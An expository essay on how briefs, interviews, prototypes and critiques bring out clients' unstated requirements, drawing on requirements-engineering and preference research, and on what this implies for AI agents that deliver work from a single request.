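# What Human Design Processes Show About How AI Agents Can Elicit Preferences

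## The design process and one-shot generation

The design process is the steps a designer or team takes to turn a client's request into finished work, such as a building, a computer program or a poster. The first request usually leaves out much of what the client will later insist on. Interviews, sketches, reviews and meetings improve the work and also bring out what the client wants, sometimes for the first time. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision, can now take the same request and return a finished product without any of those exchanges.

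### From request to delivery

In an invented but ordinary commission, the owner of a veterinary practice writes to a small design studio to ask for a page on the practice's website where people can book appointments. Before starting on the page, the designer visits and asks who books now and how, what the practice can spend, and when the page must go live. She writes up the answers in a two-page document, which the owner approves. This document is the brief, the statement of goals, constraints and context from which design work starts.

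A week later she brings a draft, an incomplete or provisional version that people can look at, try or change. Hers is a prototype, a draft that people can use, because someone can click through a booking. The receptionist tries to book in her own cat and stops at the second screen. She points out that every appointment on the page lasts fifteen minutes, but dental surgery takes a vet the whole morning, so the page will let a dozen people book the same vet at once. Unlike "I don't like it", her objection is a critique, a reasoned response to a draft that identifies what is wrong or right with it and by what standard.

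Her objection raises a question that the designer cannot settle alone. The vets want gaps between appointments to write up their notes. The owner wants a full diary. The receptionist wants to override the page when somebody arrives with a bleeding dog. All of them are stakeholders, people who are affected by the work or whose acceptance it needs, whether or not they commissioned it. The pet owners are stakeholders too, though they are not present. The designer calls a stakeholder meeting, where the practice agrees on a gap after every third appointment and an override button for the front desk. She then revises the draft. The owner tries it again and accepts it, and the page goes live.

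Software engineers have their own names for these steps. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, lists elicitation, analysis and negotiation, specification, validation, and the management of later changes. Engineers move back and forth between these steps, because analysis raises questions that only the stakeholders can answer, and validation often exposes misunderstandings that the analyst must resolve with them.

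### Requirements, preferences and specifications

A requirement is a condition the finished work must meet before the people it serves will accept it. The override button meets a requirement. A preference is a ranking of some outcomes above others, and it can be much weaker. The owner would rather have green buttons than blue ones but will pay for the page either way. If he would refuse a page with blue buttons, the preference amounts to a requirement. AI researchers tend to call both "preferences".

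A specification is a description of the work precise enough to build from and to check against, such as "the page blocks three hours for dental surgery". Work can match its specification and still fail the requirement behind it. Burkin explains how with a standard example about train doors. The requirement on the whole system is that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. Software cannot perceive a moving train, however; it can only read a speed sensor and send a signal to the doors. So the specification for the software reads differently: the door signal must be "closed" whenever the measured speed is not zero. Two further kinds of statement have to connect them. One is a fact about the world, that a train is moving exactly when its physical speed is not zero. The other is a set of assumptions about equipment, for instance that the sensor reports a non-zero speed exactly when the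 train moves. Burkin writes the relation as

*SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq*

The symbol ⊨ means that if the software requirement, the assumptions and the domain facts on the left all hold, so does the system requirement on the right. Without the assumption about the sensor, the software can meet its requirement and the doors can still open at speed.

The booking page depends on a similar assumption, that pet owners know which kind of appointment their animal needs. Nobody has checked whether they do. If they don't, the practice will want a page that also works for owners who are unsure, although it never asked for one. This is an unstated requirement, which affects whether the client accepts the result but is missing from the request. The client may not have thought to mention it, may be unable to put it into words, may not have formed a view yet, or may disagree with a colleague about it.

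Elicitation is any activity that makes an unstated requirement available to whoever does the work. A web form with a box headed "Tell us what you need" does less, because it collects only what the client is already prepared to say. Another of Burkin's examples is a program that schedules meetings by asking participants for their free dates. If they don't answer promptly, the program needs to send automatic reminders. A client might never think to ask for this feature, but an analyst can discover the need for it by asking whether people in the organisation reply to messages.

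The same step in a process can elicit requirements and improve the work. Its elicitation function is only what it reveals about the requirements. The designer learns a requirement when the receptionist explains how long surgery takes. If she spots a spelling mistake in the prototype, the page gets better, but nobody learns anything about what the practice wants.

### Two bodies of research

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out what a system should do, what qualities it should have and what constraints it must work under. Expensive failures motivated much of this work. In a widely cited 1994 survey of 365 IT executives by the consultancy Standish Group, respondents most often blamed late or over-budget projects on lack of user input and incomplete or changing requirements. Burkin notes that later researchers argued the survey probably over-represented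 troubled projects, so its exact percentages are unreliable, but that later field studies also found requirements and user involvement among the leading causes of trouble.

Design research is the study of how designers think and work. It developed from the 1960s onwards around architecture, engineering and industrial design, and many of its studies follow a few designers closely, recording what they sketch and say as they work. Generally, requirements engineers treat the client's needs as something to find and write down, while design researchers are more interested in how everyone's understanding of the problem changes once someone proposes a solution.

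A survey shows reasonably well how common the steps in the veterinary example are in software development. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2018) surveyed organisations in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. Researchers in each country drew up a list of contacts and invited one respondent per company, or one per business unit in large companies. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to answer, 228 completed the questionnaire. In one question, respondents could tick every technique they use to elicit requirements.

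| Technique | Organisations using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 73% | 67–79% |
| Facilitated meetings, including workshops | 67% | 61–73% |
| Prototyping | 58% | 52–64% |
| Scenarios (worked stories of someone using the system) | 41% | 34–47% |
| Observation of people at work | 29% | 23–35% |

Wagner and colleagues treat the first three as a leading group and do not rank them, saying that their intervals overlap. However, the intervals for interviews and prototyping do not overlap, so interviews are probably more common than prototyping. All three are clearly more common than the rest.

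These figures record which techniques organisations use, such as interviews, but don't measure whether they work. The sample wasn't random, since it grew out of the researchers' contacts, and Brazil supplied 74 of the 228 questionnaires, although answers differed little between countries. Wagner and colleagues also didn't test any propositions about customers or users, so the client's side of the exchange is missing. According to Burkin, the problems the same 228 organisations reported most often were incomplete or hidden requirements, poor communication with the customer, and changing goals or requirements, which suggests that using the techniques doesn't guarantee that an organisation will uncover the requirements.

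### What counts as one-shot

One-shot generation means producing the finished work from a single request, with no exchange with the client before delivery. An exchange is anything that carries information from the client to whoever does the work after the request has gone in, such as an answer to a question, a reaction to a draft or a veto of a plan. The request and the work can be any length. A client may attach a forty-page brief, and an agent may spend a week writing ten drafts, but the work is still one-shot if the client sees only the last draft, on delivery. It is also still one-shot if the agent sends progress reports that call for no answer.

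Human teams seldom work like this. The nearest thing in software is the waterfall model, in which a team documents the requirements in full, freezes them, and then designs, builds and tests in order. Even that model starts by eliciting requirements. Burkin notes that Royce, the engineer usually credited with the model, called the purely sequential version risky and recommended building an early pilot.

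Repeated prompting in a chat differs from one-shot generation, though individual messages can look similar. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes conversational tools, which respond to a user's requests, from agentic ones, which carry out multi-step tasks that users delegate. That distinction concerns how much the system does on its own, and one-shot generation can happen with either kind of tool. A user who asks a chatbot for a poster and prints the result has used one-shot generation. If they instead reply that the date is too small, the first poster becomes a draft and the reply a short critique of it. In that case the user did all the eliciting, but an exchange took place before they accepted a version.

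A long agent run with check-ins is not one-shot either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in the winter of 2025–26. The median turn, from when the agent started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 5% of interruptions changed the requirements mid-task. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the stops, and they describe one product used overwhelmingly for software. Still, in that setting much of the agent's work was closer to the designer's visits than to a single delivery.

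### Longer runs and the first request

The longest stretches that agents work alone are now much longer. In early January 2026 the 99.9th percentile of turns in Anthropic's data was a little over 45 minutes. In November 2026 Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, described agents building eleven features of an iPhone app in one night, over 14.6 hours. The same month Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that 1,000 agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, and Rakt (2026), in *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d'exploitation en 8 jours*, reported an operating system built by AI in eight days. These are single cases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises something closer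 to a success rate, OpenAI's estimates of its own research work. The share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. (Those hours are how long a person would need. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, which evaluates AI systems.) A longer run makes the first request matter more because it delays the client's first chance to object. A wrong guess in a 45-second turn wastes 45 seconds, but one in the first hour of Blahunka's night could have shaped the ten features that followed.

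How much this matters depends on what the request already contains. Martin and colleagues gave their agents 60 exact statements to prove, along with the definitions they needed and 47 results already proved, and a program checked every submission. The requirement and the specification were the same, so there was nothing left to elicit. METR's test tasks are also well specified by design, but METR warns that most real work draws on previous conversations and tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly credits the company's own agents with "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

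Blahunka's app is closer to an ordinary commission. One AI session acted as manager. For each feature, a fresh agent wrote a plan, the manager approved it, the agent built the feature, two AI reviewers criticised the result, and the agent fixed what they found. Like a design process, this included a plan, a draft and a critique, but none of the steps went back to Blahunka. Such reviewers can catch bugs but can't report what the app's owner would have said on seeing the screen.

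People are giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's agent, at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Developers are also working to remove pauses. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* recommends settings for "long unattended runs". Because the agent sometimes stops with a list of remaining work and an offer to continue, the guide also supplies wording to discourage this. That is a sensible fix for an agent that gives up early, but it can also remove a chance for the client to comment.

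Most clients, like the veterinary practice, make a request of a sentence or two and leave many requirements unstated. What do briefs, drafts, critiques and meetings reveal that the first request leaves out? How much of it can an agent recover? At what point do the agent's questions and suggestions start to determine what the client wants?

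## Why some requirements go unstated

A requirement the client forgot to mention calls for a different response from one that two colleagues disagree about, so designers benefit from telling the kinds of unstated requirement apart.

### Four kinds of unstated requirement

Suppose a theatre orders a poster, and the director knows it must carry the sponsor's logo but forgets to say so. This is an unspoken requirement, one that the client knows and could state if asked. A requirement is unspoken in this sense if a direct question, such as "Does anyone's logo have to appear?", would get a true answer.

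The poster must also look right for this theatre. The director cannot say what that involves, but she rejects a wrong poster within seconds. This is a tacit requirement, one that the client would notice being broken but cannot put into words beforehand. When asked directly, she shrugs, offers a vague word such as "classy", or sometimes gives a wrong answer. A better test is to show her a dozen posters in no particular order. If she keeps rejecting the same sort, she already had a standard but could not describe it.

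Some requirements are unformed, meaning that the client has no view until they see an option or learn a fact. For example, nobody at the theatre has thought about whether the poster should name the lead actor. When the designer asks, the director says "Should we?", and she doesn't object to a draft without the name. Then she learns that the actor has just won a major award, and she insists on the name. An unformed requirement differs from a tacit one because seeing a draft that violates it isn't enough to make the client object.

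Finally, a requirement may be disputed, meaning that the people concerned hold incompatible views that nobody has yet settled. For example, the playwright wants his name above the title and the director wants it below. Each answers a direct question promptly and truthfully, so a designer who asks only one of them will mistake the dispute for an unspoken requirement. The designer can check by asking someone else. Disputes can overlap with the other kinds, since two people may have clashing tastes that neither can describe.

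A request can also name a requirement without saying what would satisfy it. Burkin notes that stakeholders tend to describe qualities in general terms such as "fast", "secure" and "easy to use", and that most qualities other than performance have no agreed measure. "Easy to use" may therefore stand for several unstated requirements.

### Knowing without telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he argued that people rely on many details they cannot list while they attend to the whole those details form. A cyclist stays upright without knowing how. Most people can recognise an acquaintance at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of others. Polanyi adds that focusing fully on the details can paralyse the performance.

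One of his examples concerns Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. If people judge designs the same way, a client may miss something in a still picture that they would notice at once in a version they could use.

Polanyi also describes experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but they picked out the wrong ones when questioned. So a sincere answer to a direct question can be false, and a false answer is worse for a designer than no answer because the designer may mistake it for information.

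These cases concern skills and recognition rather than what people want, so they support the idea of tacit requirements only by analogy. Polanyi also accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the actions that make up a skill, so tacit details need not stay hidden. Similarly, a designer who watches a client reject several drafts may be able to state a standard that the client cannot.

Requirements engineers use "tacit knowledge" more broadly than Polanyi did, for anything relevant that a customer knows but doesn't pass on. *Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four ways this can happen. The customer may keep quiet for personal advantage, fail to see that the information matters, try and fail to express it, or not realise they know it. Only the last two resemble what Polanyi meant. A customer who keeps quiet for advantage could answer a question truthfully but may choose not to.

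Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues turned this idea into a framework, which Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, applied to conversations between a customer *c* and an analyst *a*. In slightly simplified notation, with *m* for the missing information and *k* for what the customer says instead, their definition is

*tacit(m) = relevant(m) ∧ accessible(c, m) ∧ ¬expressible(c, m) ∧ articulated(c, k) ∧ ¬accessible(a, m)*

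Sometimes a customer has important information but cannot express it properly, so they say something related instead. For example, one customer said that a bus-tracking system should show where the bus was. The analyst had trouble reconciling this with what he already knew, so he asked about it and learned that the customer wanted to be able to switch to another form of transport.

Ferrari and colleagues drew such cases from 34 simulated interviews, in which one of the researchers asked art historians, doctors, software engineers and others about systems they would like. One art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings. He didn't mention that many of the paintings he cared about had no digital archive until the analyst asked whether the picture archives held .jpg or .tiff files. The researchers collected 232 remarks that had confused the analyst and judged that the great majority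 had led to something the customer hadn't passed on. They classified the remarks themselves while still building their categories, and they warn readers not to generalise from the counts. Many of their examples would also count as unspoken on the direct-question test, since one good question was enough to bring out the missing information.

Questions worked less well at DNV, a company that inspects ships. Its developers were replacing the software that about 1,000 ship surveyors use, so they held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then tested the new system with the same group every two to three months. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues then spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors through storage tanks and up crane towers. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023) reports that surveyors made many decisions on "gut feeling" and preferred to phone colleagues about a problem, ignoring the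 chat function designed for this. In interviews, the surveyors had simplified their work and made it sound more orderly than it was. The study shows that developers can consult users repeatedly and still miss how they work, though it covers only one company and does not establish that surveyors were happier with software based on the observations.

Sometimes neither the client nor the analyst has the information. One of Ferrari's customers discussed a smart lift and its safety with the analyst, but neither realised that certification was an issue. Requirements engineers call this an unknown unknown. It is also an unformed requirement, because the client can't have a view on a rule they have never heard of. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, reviewed the usual techniques and found no "silver bullet" for such cases. They suggest asking a large enough sample of people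 open-ended interview questions, or observing at length in varied settings. They rate prototypes as having "limited potential" both here and for knowledge that the client has but hasn't shared. The second rating is surprising, because a client can react to a prototype without being able to put the reaction into words. The ratings are judgements about the literature, not results from a trial comparing the techniques.

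### Preferences that form during the asking

Many psychologists who study decisions think that many preferences, unlike tacit knowledge, do not exist until someone asks about them. The psychologist Paul Slovic makes this case in *The Construction of Preference*, a review of experiments that he and others had run since the 1960s. He starts from a principle that economists call procedure invariance, which holds that if a person already ranks one option above another, two equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking, just as two kinds of scale should show the same stone to be heavier.

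People in experiments repeatedly violate this principle. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

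The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen objections, including the possibility that people behave differently around psychologists, but the reversals persisted in the experiments they designed to address them.

How a question is asked can matter even more than it did in the casino. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people were asked to choose between them, 67% picked that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging from those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

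These shifts are systematic. They move in a direction that psychologists can predict, whereas careless answers would scatter. A question about price draws attention to money, so the long shot's large prize counts for more. When the experimenters replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A straight choice favours whichever option is better on the most important attribute, apparently because that is easy to justify. Another experiment tested whether the reversals came from circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. These accounted for only 10% of the reversals. The other 90% came from changing how the question was asked.

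In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that people often have no well-defined preference to state in advance because they can process only so much information. They instead construct one using whatever strategy suits the task. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) attribute the same view to Baruch Fischhoff, who argued that people construct preferences through interaction rather than retrieve them. Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, asking for a preference often helps to create it.

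If that is right, a designer cannot avoid the problem by showing options instead of asking questions. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases in which people's rankings depended on whether they judged options side by side or one at a time. A client who sees three drafts together may want something different from a client who sees only one of them.

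### The case for stable dispositions

The main reply is that people have stable dispositions, which good options reveal. On this view, the theatre director was disposed to reject certain posters before she saw them, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Some evidence supports this. Two teams of experimenters eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic's conclusion also applies only to some decisions. A new appointment diary is not an unfamiliar problem for a receptionist who has run one for twenty years.

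The experiments also measured how people ranked and priced bets, not which bets they would refuse. Someone who wavers between two bets of equal average value might refuse a third no matter how the experimenter asked. Requirements are conditions for acceptance, so they may well be more stable than preferences in general.

Even researchers who favour the constructive view can assume a stable target. Saracay and colleagues built a test for shopping agents in which simulated shoppers can state a preference about some product features when asked, but need an example or an explanation before they can form a preference about others. But each shopper has a target item from the start, and the conversation determines only which of that item's features the shopper has a view on, which is closer to revealing a preference than to constructing one.

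However, the market experiments don't show whether participants discovered a ranking they already had or adopted one during the experiment. Penalties for inconsistency reward any consistent ranking, so participants could give consistent final answers in either case.

A designer can check whether a client already held a requirement by asking about it in two ways. If the answers agree, the designer can reasonably assume the client did. If they change with the wording, the requirement is probably still unformed, and the designer's way of asking is helping to decide it.

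### Problems that depend on the solution

Some requirements only make sense once somebody has proposed a solution, so they cannot form earlier. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which popularized the term "wicked problem", makes this argument about public planning. Planners who see poverty as a weakness of the economy will look for remedies in economic policy, while those who see it as a lack of skills will look to education. Each description of the problem already suggests a kind of solution, so nobody can gather all the facts before thinking about solutions.

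Ferrari and colleagues recorded a case in which a doctor wanted software that would stop general practitioners from sending patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily. Later he complained that general practitioners often prescribed the wrong drug. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After about ten seconds, the doctor said that the number of visits was not the main objective. He wanted general practitioners to recognise when a condition might be severe.

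Rittel and Webber also stressed that people judge the same plan by different values, and that no formal rule can show who is right. So wicked problems produce disputed requirements as well as unformed ones. They argued from the nature of planning rather than from measurements, and the cases they had in mind were harder than most commissions. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, whereas a business can change its website in a week, so its owners can learn what they want by looking at versions of it.

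### A clinic's ten requirements

In another invented example, the manager of a small medical clinic asks a designer for an appointment-booking site. Patients should be able to book on their phones, see each doctor's free times and get a reminder the day before, and the site should open by 1 March. Besides these four stated requirements, six unstated ones will affect whether the clinic accepts the site.

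| Unstated requirement | Kind | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings appear in the diary program that reception already uses | Unspoken | The designer asks where bookings go now |
| The clinic can remove a doctor from the site at a day's notice | Unspoken | The designer talks to the manager in private |
| Patients who need extra time are not booked one after another | Tacit | The receptionist looks at a trial week of bookings |
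| Patients can join a waiting list when a day is full | Unformed | The manager compares drafts with and without a list |
| The site holds back some appointments for people who phone | Disputed | The staff meet and agree, or the manager decides |
| Reminders leave out the reason for the visit | Borderline: unspoken or unformed | The manager gets a trial reminder on her own phone |

The manager didn't mention the diary program because she assumed any booking site would connect to it. She didn't mention the need to remove a doctor from the list because one of the doctors is planning to leave and the staff don't know. If the designer asks in front of the staff whether the list will change, she will say no. The requirement still counts as unspoken, because she could state it if the staff weren't there.

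The receptionist fills the diary by feel. If a man who walks slowly and a woman who brings an interpreter both want Tuesday morning, she puts them at opposite ends of it. When asked how she does her job, she says she gives people the first gap. She believes this, but it isn't what she does. When she sees a trial week, she points at Tuesday and says it will run an hour late. She and the designer can then work out the rule together and state it as an ordinary requirement.

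When the designer asks what should happen when a day is fully booked, the manager supposes that the page should say so, and she is content with a draft that does. Then she sees a version that lets patients join a waiting list and get a text if somebody cancels, and she won't go back to the first. She may have had a stable preference for a full diary all along, which the list serves. But the designer couldn't have worked out the waiting list from that aim alone, because it could also have led her to overbook or to charge for missed appointments.

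The doctors want every appointment to be bookable on the site. The receptionist wants to reserve half for phone bookings, because many older patients only phone. Both sides know what they want and can explain why, so further interviews would give the designer better arguments but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The reminder is harder to classify. The manager has never thought about what it should contain. If the designer asks whether a message that other people might see on a locked phone should give the reason for the visit, the manager says no at once. If asked instead whether the reminder should mention the reason so that patients bring the right papers, she might say yes. Refusing both times would suggest that she already had a commitment to confidentiality, so the requirement was unspoken. If her answers differ, the requirement is unformed. A trial message on her own phone would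 let her weigh patients' privacy against the reminder's usefulness before she decides.

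## The brief and the client interview

A designer can uncover some of the clinic's unstated requirements before drawing anything, by interviewing the manager and writing a brief. Some clients make this harder by contradicting themselves. A graphic designer interviewed for *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård et al., 2025) summed up what they say: "You have complete creative freedom. But you don't. But you do."

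### Brief, specification and contract

A brief settles fewer details than a specification. The clinic's brief might require that patients who can't use a website can still get an appointment. The specification might require the site to hold back four appointments per doctor until noon. A programmer can build from the specification and test the result against it. The brief is too general for that, but it gives the designer a reason to prefer one specification to another.

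Paludan and colleagues call the brief "a form of contract" because it defines what the designer will make while leaving open how. An industrial designer told them he also uses it to check that clients agree on what the project is. A client's agreement helps if there is an argument later, but it doesn't show the brief is complete. The vet in the first example approved a brief that left out how long dental surgery takes.

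### What writing a brief does

Writing the brief makes the client choose between requirements that conflict. In conversation, the clinic's manager can ask for a website that is cheap, ready by March and tailored to each doctor. Once she writes the budget and the deadline beside the list of features, she can see that she can't have all three.

A written brief also lets a trained reader look for gaps. Someone who has built several booking sites knows that such sites usually have to connect to an existing diary, and will ask about one if the brief doesn't mention it. The manager is unlikely to notice the gap herself because she took the connection for granted.

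Finally, the brief gives the designer a description of the problem that she can question. Design researchers, notably Kees Dorst, call it "reframing" when a designer proposes a different account of the problem, which opens up different solutions. Suppose the brief explains that the clinic wants a booking site because its phone line is always busy. The designer asks what people call about and learns that half want test results. A booking site won't help those callers, so she suggests treating the job as one about phone calls rather than appointments. She could not have done this if the brief had listed only the site's features.

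The designers Paludan and colleagues interviewed wanted clients to describe their needs and leave the solutions to the designers. That would leave more room for reframing the problem, but Paludan and colleagues note a possible conflict of interest, since it also protects the designers' role. Architects were more willing to design together with their clients, who often use the building themselves.

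Writing up an interview loses information too. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) reports 14 studies, with 134 participants, that checked which concepts, processes and requirements people picked up from an interview. Participants identified far more of them when asked what they had learned than when writing a report. More experienced analysts did not do noticeably better. A designer who conducts the interview and then does the work still remembers what she left out of the brief, but an agent that receives only the brief lacks that information.

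### How questions change the answers

Rogich and Browne (1998), in *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, tested whether the wording of questions affects how many requirements an interviewer collects. They asked 45 adults who used computers at work what an online grocery shop should do. Such shops were rare then, so the participants had probably never considered the question. An interviewer who didn't know the hypotheses asked each participant one of three sets of questions. Each set was used with 15 people and had roughly the same number of prompts.

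One set of prompts consisted of plain who, what, when, where, how and why questions. Another, the "semantic" set, followed a theory of how people organise knowledge. Rogich and Browne designed the third, called "task characteristics", to cover goals, processes, tasks and data. It also included prompts to counter overconfidence and the tendency to mention only what comes easily to mind. *Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation* (Jan, 2016) gives "Who uses the system?" as an example of a plain question and "Why would your customers not want to use the system?" as an example of a task characteristics question.

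| Average per person | Plain questions | Semantic | Task characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 30.8 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| Broad categories mentioned | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed categories mentioned | 3.1 | 6.2 | 19.3 |

The task characteristics questions brought out more than twice as many requirements as the plain ones, and much more detail. The difference in the number of broad categories was not statistically significant, and all three groups tended to mention the same categories most often. Rogich and Browne's conclusion that using more than one set of questions would be redundant goes too far, because fifteen people per group is too few to rule out a difference of two categories, and people can emphasise the same categories while asking for different things within them.

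The count also doesn't show how many of the 66 requirements would have affected whether anyone accepted the shop. Since the participants were new to the idea, they probably formed many of their requirements during the interview. Anyone asked why customers might stay away will think of reasons, and Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests that a different question could have produced different reasons.

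*An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001) reported the same advantage, but apparently from the same experiment, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. Jan repeated the comparison with 97 students, who answered written questionnaires about a computer game. The task characteristics questions again produced more requirements. However, there were 24 of them and only 16 plain questions, so the extra questions may explain part of the difference.

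Good prompts seem to help the interviewer as well as the client. Aranda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pitts and Browne asked 54 practising analysts to interview someone about an online grocery shop. Each analyst did one interview without set questions and another with prompts. Specific prompts designed to get round analysts' mental obstacles led to more requirements, and a more complete set, than general who-and-what prompts did. Aranda and colleagues also review an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru, in which novices with a structured list of questions did better than experienced interviewers without one. The interviews were about how managers decide on investments, and the list came from an existing model of business decisions. So a good list can make up for inexperience, at least where somebody already understands the subject well enough to write it.

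### Misunderstandings as clues

No list can anticipate everything a client will say. Ferrari and colleagues, whose simulated interviews supplied several of the earlier examples, argue that interviewers should use their own confusion as a guide. In their account, the interviewer first gives the client's words a meaning. He then compares that meaning with what he has already understood about the requirements, the reasons for them and the client's work. Leaving out the subscripts, they write

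*accessible = interpretable ∧ acceptable*

The interviewer understands the client only if he can interpret what the client says and the interpretation fits. If either condition fails, he knows he is missing something. For instance, an art historian said he attributed paintings by "connoisseurship", a term the interviewer didn't know. Asking about such a term can bring out knowledge the client would not have thought to explain.

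A wrong but plausible interpretation is more dangerous, because nothing prompts the interviewer to ask about it. The clinic's manager wants the site to show "each doctor's free times". The designer takes this to mean every gap in the diary, but the manager means only the gaps that reception has released. Both readings make sense, so the misunderstanding goes unnoticed in the interview and may end up in the brief. Listening to the interview again can help. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) found that going back over interviews revealed many ambiguities that had been missed.

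### AI help with interviews and questionnaires

Software can now help interviewers during an interview. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared two groups of graduate students with industry experience. The first group, of 21, had no training, but an AI system wrote their questions, ticked off topics as they came up and suggested follow-ups on request. The second group, of 22, had an hour's class and two instructional videos but no AI help.

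The AI-assisted interviewers covered fewer topics, 9.6 on average against 14.5, but asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions per topic. Their interviews also yielded slightly more detailed requirements. Which approach is better depends on the job, because an interviewer who covers fewer topics may miss requirements in the ones left out. The groups differed in training as well as AI help, so either or both could explain these results. The AI's scripts also scored higher for quality, 92.8 out of 100 against 74.8. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used published interviewing advice both to instruct the AI and to score the scripts.

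A person led the conversation in that study, but some agents now question users themselves. Paludan and colleagues tried this with a tool that prepares clients for a first meeting with a designer. They interviewed 11 designers from 10 companies, built the tool, tested it on 50 mock clients and took it back to seven of the companies. The mock clients imagined they were about to discuss the visual identity of their workplace, an association or an invented project. About half answered a chatbot and the rest filled in a form. Within each group, some typed all their answers, while others could also choose from written options, pairs of adjectives, images and colours.

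A researcher scored the clarity of each answer from 0 to 2 without knowing which version it came from. The chatbot raised the clarity of typed answers by 0.21 points and of choice-based answers by 0.50. Offering choices raised clarity by 0.36 points with the chatbot but by only about 0.06 without it, a figure calculated from the other differences. A top score meant complete sentences without significant grammatical problems, and the AI wrote the options in the chatbot version, so some of the gain may reflect its grammar rather than clearer thinking by the client. Paludan and colleagues report no similar gain in how relevant or specific the answers were.

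The mock clients rated the chatbot versions 0.64 points lower for dependability and the choice-based versions 0.50 points lower. Dependability roughly means how predictable the tool was and how far they felt in control. Some complained that they couldn't go back and correct an answer, or that the options didn't fit. The chatbot followed up only on answers shorter than 60 characters, usually with a general request to elaborate, and it sometimes asked for information the person had already given. A chatbot that interviewed better might lose less trust.

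None of the versions made people feel significantly better prepared than the others, and nobody in the test was buying a design. Still, some participants found it useful when the tool rephrased their answers. One felt this let them be more critical of those answers, but another said the AI had made things up. One designer wanted to see the original answers before the AI's interpretation, and another was willing to trust an interpretation that the client had approved.

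### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of AI tools to describe a project lasting several months, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system. Participants had 20 minutes for each version, and the order varied. The documents for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice as long as those for the colleague, which had an average of 175.

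Participants told the colleague the goal and why it mattered, suggested directions and left room for judgement. They all specified what the AI should produce, half listed where it should look for information, and about half told it when to stop and check in. One participant, planning a home renovation, named the city departments, neighbourhood records and social media posts that the AI should consult. He would have given a person only the first two paragraphs of the brief, because anyone worth hiring would know to go to the planning department.

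Many of the extra instructions were attempts to state unspoken requirements. One engineer worried that an AI told only to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, but he expected a colleague to realise that the project needed something simple. Participants said that both versions of their documents felt complete, even though one was twice as long as the other. Whether a brief feels complete therefore depends partly on what its author expects the reader to work out.

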